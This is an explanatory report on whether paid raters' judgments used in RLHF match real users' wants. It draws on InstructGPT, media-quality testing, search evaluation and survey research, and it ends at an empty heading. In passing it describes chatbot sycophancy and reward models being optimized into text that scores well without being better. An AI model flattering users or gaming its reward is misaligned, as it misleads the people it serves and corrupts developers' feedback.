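# Do paid raters' judgments match what real users want from AI systems?

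## How human judgments are collected, and what a match with users would mean

Companies that build AI chatbots such as ChatGPT pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. They use the judgments in training, to push a model toward answers people rate well, and in testing, to decide which of two versions is better. Someone who does this work under written guidelines is a rater (also called an annotator or labeler in research papers). A user is someone who uses the same system for their own purposes, such as fixing a spreadsheet or talking through a quarrel with a sister.

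Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, that raters who work from guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Testing that claim takes care, because "raters disagree with users" can describe several different situations, some of which are not a problem.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. It starts from a language model that has learned only to continue text, which makes it a poor assistant. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story.

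The developer gathers prompts, the questions and requests that people type, and has the model write two or more responses to each. A rater reads the prompt and the responses, then uses the guidelines to pick the better response. This recorded choice is called a preference label. The label is only a relative judgment, since both responses may be wrong and the chosen one just less so, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

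Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score $r$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log P$ for the chosen response, averaged over all the labels. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31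 if it scores it one point below.

Finally the developer trains the language model itself to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses $y$ that the model $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates the raters' judgments, and optimizing hard against it tends to produce text that scores well without being better. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the same labels.

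These formulas don't include who made a choice or why, so a label from a tired contractor counts as much as one from a person whose visa depends on the answer.

### The people who trained InstructGPT

Few developers have described their raters in any detail. The standard example is still an early paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

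OpenAI's researchers screened candidates by checking how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also graded each candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts. Those who passed got detailed instructions and a chat room where the researchers answered questions about hard cases. These raters wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model.

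The training worked very well by the raters' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test or supplied training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on the particular tastes of the original 40 people. But the second group came from the same vendors and did the same job, so their agreement is good evidence that raters resemble other raters, not that they resemble users.

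The raters also did not match one another very closely. Those in the training group agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time. These figures are a useful yardstick for how closely raters match users, since a 95% match would far exceed the raters' agreement with one another.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model on the preferences of paid contractors, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked on prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent. They added that the customers' interests might differ from those of the people who use the customers' products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

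The collection of human judgments has since become more industrial. Lambert describes professional workforces, instructions that cover many corner cases, and contracts in which half a million dollars is a small order. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels too, though developers of the latest models have not disclosed what share.

### What users leave behind

Users also pass judgment, often without meaning to. A user signal is anything they do that a developer reads as a verdict on a response. The main ones are these:

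- A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a direct verdict on one response, from the minority of users who bother to click.
- An emoji reaction, such as the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, says more about warmth than about correctness.
- A side-by-side choice comes from a product that shows two responses and asks the user to pick one, as ChatGPT has done.
- The next message may contain thanks, a correction, or the same question again in angrier words.
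- Carrying on with the conversation may mean that the user is interested, or that the first answer failed.
- A return visit the next day suggests that the product is worth something to the person, though not which response earned the visit.

Developers often compare such signals in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product. Engagement is how often and how much people use a product. User signals have their own biases, and Han and colleagues call theirs practical proxies for satisfaction.

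### Ecological validity

Psychologists have long worried that their laboratory findings may not hold outside the laboratory. Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean the degree to which a result obtained under test conditions holds in ordinary use. But Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term in the 1940s, used it to mean the correlation coefficient between a sensory cue and the thing in the world it stands for, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing a stranger's age. If wrinkles correlate strongly with age, they have high ecological validity as a cue, whether or not the person guessing pays attention to them.

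Raters usually can't see whether a response helped anybody, but they can see its length, tone, neat formatting and air of confidence. Each of these cues has some correlation with real help to the user, though it may be weak.

Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025) criticize the newer sense in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*. Of the 118 engineering papers they examined with the term in the title or abstract, 44 never used it again and another 37 used it without defining it. Their more serious complaint is that the term conflates the realism of the test conditions with the extent to which the results carry over, as if the first guaranteed the second. A developer could have raters work from home, in the real app, and still collect choices that no user would make.

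Brunswik's separate idea of representative design applies directly to the problem with raters. According to *Keep it real*, he accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people to represent a population but did not choose their tasks the same way. He argued that they had to sample situations as well if they wanted their results to generalize. A developer who responds to criticism by hiring a more representative pool of raters has met only half of that demand, because the tasks also need to be representative.

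### Five differences between rating and using

*Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a study of recorded sound environments, lists three requirements for ecological validity: representative participants, representative conditions, and task instructions that prompt the same thinking as everyday life. For chatbots, a slightly finer division helps because a rating task can differ from real use in at least five ways.

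Paid raters and users are different people. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had also selected raters who tended to agree with its researchers.

Paid raters and real users judge different prompts. For the first InstructGPT models, the raters had to write the prompts themselves because customers were not yet sending many instructions. Later prompts came from customers. Nearly 46% of those asked the model to generate text, and about 8% were chat. Public research datasets of the time leaned toward classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on two such datasets did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a version trained on the raters' sample answers. Ouyang and colleagues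 attribute this partly to the mix of tasks.

Raters usually judge answers to questions that someone else asked. A participant rating comes from the person who took part in the conversation, and an outsider rating comes from someone who only reads it afterwards. Outsiders have to guess what the asker meant and why the answer mattered. OpenAI at first had raters mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Outsiders may still be better at spotting sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because the person being flattered may be the least likely to mark it down. For this reason, Lambert reports, it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, a question he traces to the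 researcher John Schulman. Raters can also be participants. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, they held the conversation themselves and chose between two replies as they went, though they did so as part of a job.

Raters also follow instructions that users don't have. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater, following the instructions correctly, could prefer one response when labeling and the other in the evaluation. Instructions can also affect the model in unintended ways. When asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model tends to hedge partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

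The last difference is that raters judge a response right after reading it, while users also see how it works out later. A user may click a thumbs-up straight away, but then find that the code crashes, or learn how a landlord replies to a letter the AI drafted.

An ordinary comparison of raters with users involves several of the five differences at once. If the two groups disagree, they may have different tastes, or one group may have known what the question was for. A study that holds the prompts and responses fixed and changes only the judge is much more informative.

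### How a gap can appear when nobody disagrees

A difference in the mix of prompts can create a gap between raters and users even when their tastes are the same. In this invented example, raters compare models A and B and prefer A's response 60% of the time on factual prompts and 40% of the time on personal prompts. Factual prompts make up 80% of the rater set, so A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. If users have the same tastes but only 40% of their prompts are factual, A's win rate among users is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%.

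| Who judges | Share of factual prompts | A wins, factual | A wins, personal | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Users with the same tastes | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Users with different tastes | 40% | 50% | 60% | 56% |

A developer would release A based on the raters' judgments and B based on the users', even though the two groups agree about every response. With these preferences, the winner changes when the share of factual prompts crosses one half. In the bottom row, the users differ from the raters on both kinds of prompt, yet the overall figures happen to match exactly.

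The first kind of gap is easy to fix if the developer knows what users ask and has A's win rate for each kind of prompt, because the developer then only has to reweight those rates. Reweighting can't fix the gap if the rater set has no personal prompts, and it can fix only part of it if "personal" covers both recipes and grief. The same problem arises in training, where a reward model best fits the kinds of prompts most common in its data. Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that one of the basic weaknesses of RLHF is that developers fit reward models to a closed set of preference data that does not match what end users bring.

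### Four things that "what users want" can mean

"What users want" can mean several things. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay, and it writes the whole essay. She gives it a thumbs-up, which is approval in the moment. The following week she comes back with the next essay, so the chatbot is also what she chooses to use. At the end of term she might say she would rather have had a tutor who made her do the writing, which is what she endorses on reflection. What benefits her is a separate question, and she can be mistaken about it. Her exam results would be some evidence.

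User signals mostly capture the first two, because those are easy to record. Economists have argued for decades about how far the second can stand in for the third. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who buys cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them is an example of both.

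Guidelines for raters can aim at any of the four. OpenAI's rule for borderline cases was to ask which response the rater would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help, which is close to approval in the moment. Under the same guidelines, raters had to mark down bad real-world advice even if it was welcome, which is a rule about benefit. Raters may therefore disagree with users' thumbs-ups because they are following the guidelines as intended. Even perfect agreement would not be very reassuring, since both groups might like flattery.

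### What raters are for

Whether a gap between raters' judgments and users' wants is a fault depends on what raters are supposed to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for them, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide themselves. A developer should then hire people who reproduce the designers' verdicts, check their work against answers the designers wrote, and overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because of the 75% cutoff and the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. He argues that if this is the raters' role, complaints that they do not represent the public are misplaced. For example, if a company wants its chatbot to sound neutral, raters who mark down gushing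 answers are doing what they were hired to do, even if users enjoy the gushing.

InstructGPT's designers wanted a model that acts on the user's intentions, and they asked raters to work out what the writer of each prompt had meant. Coyne notes that designers' preferences can be about other people's preferences, and that raters ought then to track those. So a rater who misread what an InstructGPT user wanted had failed the designers as well as the user. The designers intended raters' judgments to differ from users' wishes only where the guidelines put truth or safety first.

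Raters who supply evidence tell designers something they didn't already know. That evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, and this determines what the raters' judgments should match. If the question is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug, the developer should hire people who know about drugs, and their judgments are no less sound if users prefer the wrong answer. If the question is whether a community finds it offensive to repeat a slur from a popular song, raters work like respondents in a poll. They are wrong if they differ from the community whose views they are meant to report, because those views are the only standard. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant as a case where raters supplied evidence, because the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

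Authority is the most demanding role. Raters' judgments count here because the raters are a random or representative sample of the population, a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees. Coyne would use this role for politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The sample represents the whole public, including people who never use a chatbot but are affected by it, so a mismatch with users is again not necessarily a fault, though a mismatch with the public would be. One objection is that paid raters answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that institutions sometimes set up bodies and then leave them alone, as governments do with independent agencies. That is true, but it requires the company not to interfere, and dropping raters for disagreeing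 with its researchers is interference.

In practice the roles get mixed. OpenAI's instructions told raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, their own judgment or the standards of the community. He recommends using separate raters and separate rules for style, offensiveness and factual accuracy. Most developers still train on a single overall choice between two responses. When a rater's choice differs from a user's, developers can't tell from the label alone whether the rater was following the company's taste in tone, knew a relevant fact such as the right dose, or misunderstood the question.

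## Older evidence from tests of picture, sound and search quality

Telephone engineers have asked people to rate the sound quality of calls since the early days of the technology. Makers of television systems and search engines later did the same with pictures and search results. They all needed to know whether laboratory ratings would hold in ordinary use, and they have had decades to study the question.

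### The mean opinion score

In a standard test, a person watches or listens to a short clip and rates it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad, which the experimenter turns into a number from 5 down to 1. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating from everyone who judged the clip:

$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the rating from person $i$ and $N$ is the number of people. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of $N$. If individual ratings of a clip have a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure), the 95% margin is about 0.32 points either way with 24 people and 0.16 with 96.

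The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the rules for these tests. The main ones are these:

| Standard | What people rate | Where they do it |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T P.800 | Speech over a telephone system | Laboratory |
| ITU-R BT.500 | Television pictures | Tightly controlled laboratory |
| ITU-T P.910 | Video on the internet, phones and laptops | Laboratory, with looser rules |
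| ITU-T P.913 | Video and sound on flat screens and mobile devices | Anywhere, if the experimenter reports the conditions |
| ITU-T P.808 | Speech | Online, on the participants' own devices |

The strict tests try to keep anything except picture or sound quality from affecting the ratings. Experimenters control the lighting, the background noise, the color of the walls, the monitor's calibration and the viewer's distance from it. They use short clips, train people on a few examples first, and shuffle the order for each person. P.913 dropped much of this control. It leaves the room, screen and rating scale flexible but requires detailed reporting, as Pinson and Janowski (2014) explain in *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation*. The ITU withdrew P.913 in 2024 after moving its content into P.910, according to the video software company Fora Soft.

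### The same clips in ten settings

Two of the engineers who later criticized the term "ecological validity" had already measured how much the test setting affects ratings. In *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson, Janowski and colleagues, 2012), six laboratories in four countries ran the same test in ten settings. Six were controlled rooms, and four were public places such as a cafeteria, where other people were talking and going about their business. Everyone rated the same 60 ten-second clips, ranging from clean originals to badly degraded copies.

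The clips' relative scores were very consistent across settings, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the average scores from any two settings. The absolute scores were less consistent. One group, which watched on a tablet, gave scores that averaged 0.47 points higher than another group's. An MOS of 3.8 therefore means little unless the same people have also rated something else for comparison.

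The number of participants mattered most, followed by differences between individuals, while wall color, lighting and background noise hardly mattered. Pinson and colleagues recommended at least 24 participants in a controlled room and estimated that a test in a public place would need 35 to separate good clips from bad ones equally well. Fora Soft reports that P.910 now sets the same two minimums. Pinson and colleagues concluded that a laboratory test accurately predicts how people perceive quality where they actually use a device.

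That conclusion depends on the wide range of quality in the clips. Suppose that true quality varies between clips with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and that each group's average scores add independent noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The correlation between two groups' scores is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

This is also the reliability of either group's scores, meaning the share of their variation that is not noise. In an invented example where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the correlation is 0.96 if the clips' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.5 if it has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Pinson and colleagues also found a lower correlation when they kept only clips from a narrower part of the scale. A chatbot developer choosing between two good versions of a model is comparing a similarly narrow range of quality, so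 a high correlation across models that range from terrible to excellent would be little help.

The instructions also limit what the result covers. Most viewers at home would care about how much they liked the program, but the experimenters told participants to ignore the program and judge the reproduction. They removed only one participant for misunderstanding the task, a man who had been rating how much he liked the program.

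### Crowds instead of laboratories

P.808 moves the speech test online, where people listen in their own rooms on their own equipment. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built a version for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They had workers there rate 200 speech files that a laboratory had already tested, covering 50 kinds of signal damage. With 96 votes for each kind of damage from both the crowd and the laboratory, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.954.

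Naderi and Cutler then ran another test to compare four programs that remove background noise, repeating it on five days with different workers each time. Average scores drifted from one run to the next, as they had between Pinson's settings. They corrected for this by subtracting the score that the same workers gave to the untreated recording. This raised the reliability of a single run from 0.72 to 0.91, by a measure that counts such drift as an error.

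Crowd workers had to pass a hearing test and show that their surroundings were quiet enough to hear differences. They also rated some clips with known answers. Absolute scores from workers who got these wrong were nearly useless, with a reliability of 0.06, compared with 0.71 for workers who got them right. Naderi and Cutler warn that these figures don't show the exact effect of the check, because the groups differed in size. Still, careful screening seems to have mattered more than using a special room.

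These results are encouraging for anyone who hires raters. But everyone in these comparisons was doing a rating task, whether in a laboratory, in a cafeteria or at home. They had not chosen the clips and had no reason to care how the clips ended.

### Viewers who leave

Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013), in *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, studied people who had chosen what to watch. TV Technology's *Research quantifies how video stream quality affects viewer behavior* reports that they analyzed records of 6.7 million viewers who played 23 million videos over ten days. They used a quasi-experimental design, comparing viewers who met a fault with similar viewers who did not, rather than assigning faults at random as an A/B test would. This is much better than a plain correlation, because people with slow connections may differ from other viewers in many ways, but it can't rule out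 differences that the records don't show.

Viewers began to give up when a video took more than two seconds to start, and each further second raised the abandonment rate by 5.8%. Krishnan and Sitaraman also found that people whose video froze for a total of 1% of its length watched 5% less of it than similar viewers with no freezes. Viewers whose video failed were 2.32% less likely to come back to the site within a week.

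A failed video is about the worst experience a streaming service can give, yet the last figure shows that it barely changed whether people returned, presumably because they had other reasons to visit the site. Return visits are therefore a poor way to detect a bad experience, and a chatbot developer who relied on them could miss a serious fault.

Standard short-clip ratings would miss these effects. The clip has already loaded, so raters don't wait for it to start. It lasts ten seconds, too short for a freeze after four minutes, and raters have agreed to watch to the end. Krishnan and Sitaraman did not collect ratings, so their work can't show whether viewers would leave the videos that raters score badly, but it does identify problems that the usual test doesn't include.

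Test designers have responded to this. ITU (2021) gave longer stalls their own section in the last edition of P.913. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an association of engineers, has worked on tests in which each person sees a clip only once. Tests of adaptive streaming, which changes the picture quality as the connection changes, need clips of around five minutes. VQEG's *Audiovisual HD* page notes that this rules out the traditional design, in which people see each scene 10 to 25 times, so using more realistic clips means collecting fewer repeated comparisons.

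### Relevance judgments and successful searches

Search engines are closer to chatbots, because people use both to get help with a question. The usual laboratory test doesn't involve searchers. Assessors mark documents as relevant or not relevant to a written topic. Researchers then run fixed queries through rival systems and use those marks to score the results, a procedure called batch evaluation.

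Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. Average precision combines them by averaging the precision at the rank of each relevant document. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A system that ranks them first and second gets 1.

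Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether people search better with the system that scores higher. They first ran batch tests on 14 old topics to find a clearly better system. Okapi, a method that weighs the words in a document differently from the standard method, raised average precision by 81%. They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search a newspaper archive on six new topics, using both systems through the same interface. The searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

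Searchers found 33% of the known answers on average with the standard system and 39% with Okapi. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar topic. On a topic about falling birth rates, Okapi's average precision was more than four times the standard system's, but searchers did no better with it. Okapi scored worse in the batch test on two other topics, but searchers did no worse with it.

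Hersh and colleagues concluded that batch tests and tests with users do not give the same results. The overall averages support this only weakly. When they repeated the batch test on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%, close to the searchers' 18.2% gain in answers found. With six topics and 24 people, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The mismatch on individual topics is stronger evidence, because a very large improvement in the ranking made no visible difference to the people who used it.

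People can make up for a poor search engine by searching more. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, describe an experiment by Smith and Kantor in which one version of a web search engine showed only the results from rank 300 onward. The 36 participants found relevant items about as successfully as they did with the normal version, but they typed more queries. Measuring only their success would have missed this extra effort.

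### Contrary evidence from side-by-side choices

Sanderson and colleagues suspected that researchers had trouble finding differences because searchers adapt so well, so they had 296 Mechanical Turk workers compare lists of results directly. The workers saw a description of what someone wanted to find and picked the better of two top-ten lists. The lists came from 19 entries in a search competition.

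Sanderson and colleagues compared these choices with a measure called nDCG, which gives a relevant result less credit the further down the list it appears. In its common form, a relevant result gets full credit in first place, half credit in third place and one-third credit in seventh. The score is the total credit divided by the highest possible total. Most workers preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of pairs and the other list in 27%, and the rest were ties.

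This is real agreement, especially because the researchers deliberately chose similar lists. But much of it came from easy cases, where one list had no relevant results. Workers agreed with nDCG on 72% of those pairs, compared with 58% of pairs where both lists had at least one relevant result. On the latter pairs, a simple count of relevant results matched the workers' choice only 49% of the time. In their comments, workers also mentioned advertisements, trustworthy sources, dead links and how easy the results were to read, which relevance marks don't cover.

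The workers earned eight cents for five comparisons and had to imagine that they wanted the information, so they were not ordinary users. The experiment is good evidence that one group of paid judges, marking documents one at a time, can predict the choices of another paid group that compares whole lists. Sanderson and colleagues warned that such choices do not show whether people are more satisfied with a search or more likely to complete their task. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Hersh and colleagues, since people may prefer the better list and still do equally well with the worse one.

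### Relevant, useful and satisfying

A page can be relevant to a query but useless to the person who typed it, perhaps because they have already read it or can't follow the jargon. For *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, Mao and colleagues (2016) had people carry out search tasks in a laboratory and report how useful the documents were and how satisfied they felt. Outside assessors judged the documents' relevance. A measure based on the users' usefulness judgments tracked their satisfaction better than one based on the assessors' relevance judgments.

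This comparison can't explain the gap on its own, because both the judge and the question differ. Mao and colleagues also asked outside assessors to judge usefulness, and found that the assessors could do this when they knew more about the search. So at least part of the gap comes from missing information, which a company can supply, rather than from a difference in taste.

Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, tried the same remedy with an AI judge. They gave a language model the searcher's background and goal, along with a record of which documents the searcher clicked, in what order, and how long they spent reading. The model's labels matched users' own judgments of usefulness better than third-party assessors' labels did. However, because it uses clicks and reading times, the method still relies partly on observing users. It also judges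 only the documents that people clicked, on average fewer than two per query, so it can't detect a useful page that nobody clicked.

### Interleaving

Search companies can also compare two systems on people who don't know they are in a test. Sanderson and colleagues recount that Joachims found in 2002 that people given poorer results still clicked the top ones, so counting clicks on each system separately could mislead. His solution was interleaving, which mixes the results of both systems into one list.

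One common version works like picking teams in a playground. A coin toss decides which system goes first, and that system places its top result in the list. The other system then adds its highest-ranked result not already there. They continue, with a new coin toss for each pair of picks, until the list is full. The user sees an ordinary page of results. Each click counts for the system that contributed the result, and the system with more clicks wins that search.

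Suppose that after many searches, leaving out ties, one system has won 3,100 and the other 2,900. If the systems were equally good, each would win about 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 39. The first system's total is 100 higher than that, or about 2.6 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The test can detect such a small advantage because the same person judges both systems at the same moment, whereas in an A/B test one group may happen to contain more people who click on everything.

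Interleaving solves several problems with raters because it relies on clicks from real users, who have their own questions and haven't been given guidelines. But a click shows only that a result's title and summary looked promising, so users also click on results whose headlines exaggerate what the page offers.

### How far this applies to AI conversations

The advice about scores applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Comparisons carry over between groups of raters better than absolute ratings do, so a developer learns very little if average satisfaction with a chatbot rises from 4.1 to 4.3 after a change of raters. It would help to have the new raters also score some old responses, as Naderi and Cutler's workers did with the untreated recording. The advice about the number of raters applies too, since a preference label is one person's judgment, while P.910 calls for at least 24 people per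 clip.

The high correlations between ratings made in laboratories and in cafeterias are much harder to apply to AI conversations. A damaged picture or recording has an original, and quality means closeness to it. In one standard test, people hear the original first and then rate how annoying the damage is in the copy. Replies in a conversation have no such original to match, so two good replies to someone who has just lost a job may share hardly a sentence, and which is better depends on the person.

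In Pinson's international test, half of the source scenes included speech or singing in English, but participants did not have to know English. Language made no significant difference to the scores. People can notice a blocky picture or a crackling voice without understanding the words, but judging an AI-written letter to a landlord requires understanding it.

Evidence from search applies to AI systems better than evidence from picture and sound tests, because the relevance of a search result, like the quality of an AI system's answer, depends on what the user needs. It suggests that raters should know the user's situation, and that developers should measure how much effort users spend as well as whether they succeed. Chatbots are a harder case than search because people can usually see that search results are bad and try again, whereas a chatbot may give a single fluent answer whose error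 the user doesn't notice and so doesn't try to correct.

A developer also can't interleave two chatbots' replies line by line, because the result would make no sense. Showing two complete replies is the nearest equivalent, but the user has to read both and knows they are being compared. Fixed queries are also a problem, because a user's second message in a conversation depends on the first reply, whereas a search query stays the same whichever system answers it. If a developer replays old messages to a new model, some may refer to advice that model never gave.

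A half-second delay on a telephone line does not affect a recording of one voice, but it makes two people talk over each other. P.800 therefore covers both tests in which people listen to recordings and tests in which they hold a conversation over the system and then rate it. Having outsiders read finished chats is equivalent to a listening test. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023) note in *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* that another standard, P.804, is aimed at conversation tests and has people rate noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness separately during the listening phase.

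## What survey research shows about raters' answers

A preference label is an answer to a survey question. Like a polling firm, the developer chooses the respondents, words the question, sets the possible answers and pays people to respond. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer a question even when they have no opinion about it, and that small changes to the wording or format can change their answers. A mismatch between raters and users may therefore come from the survey rather than from a difference in what the two groups want.

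### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions at different times. People with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply Converse's work and later research that built on it to AI training. For example, a rater comparing "Hi there! How can I help?" with "Hello! What can I do for you?" may have no preference but will have to pick one if the screen has no button for a tie.

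A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In a classic experiment, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether a celebrity is a good role model. A rater may find this tactful after reading three preachy answers, but evasive after reading three that dodged the question. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference gives the developer some information, because the rater does care about both tact and directness.

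Satisficing means settling for an answer that is good enough instead of weighing all the options. A rater comparing two 600-word essays on tax law can satisfice by reading only the opening lines and picking the essay with neater headings. Some survey respondents go further and give false answers to shorten the survey, as Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Kern and colleagues give the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television, even though the choice is the same. They add that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare two paths through a task, changing only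 the question between groups. The researchers looked for questions that would push people's choices in different directions, and favored "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" A path that gives up a quick reward to get into a good position could win on the first question and lose on the second. Chatbot raters face a similar difference if one set of guidelines asks which response is more helpful and another asks which they would rather receive.

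Order and position can also affect people's choices without their knowing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. When two chatbot responses are about equally good, raters may similarly favor the one on a particular side of the screen, so careful developers randomize which side each response appears on.

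A rater can avoid all these problems and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant. One person may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as practical, and each may apply their reading consistently. This seems to be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements between raters into ten kinds and found that most came from causes such as vague tasks or different tastes in style, rather than from simple error.

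### The same items in a different format

Kern and colleagues measured how much the layout of a rating task affects raters' answers. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants, and asked them to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person got one of five layouts at random. For each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

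When the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, people marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. They marked 33.5% as hate speech when they checked all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0% in the layout where the question about offensive language came first. Satisficing could explain the low figures for the single screen, where people could tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Marking a tweet is a different task from choosing between two chatbot responses, but the random assignment makes this strong evidence that layout alone can change labels.

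In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. Each student judged 40 pairs twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. Dsouza and Kovatchev then compared the response favored by each student's separate scores with the student's direct choice.

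A student's answers in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a third possible answer. That is about as often as different students agreed with each other in the direct-choice format (59%). Most mismatches were mild, with a preference in one format and a tie in the other. Only 12% of cases were reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but the students did each format only once, so some of the mismatch could come from the inconsistency anyone shows when repeating a task.

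Students agreed with each other about as much when they chose between two responses as when they scored each one separately. This counts against the common belief that choices give cleaner data than scores. Users usually see one response and give it a thumbs-up or nothing, so if raters choose between responses side by side, the difference in format alone could produce a mismatch between their judgments and users' reactions.

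### Who answers

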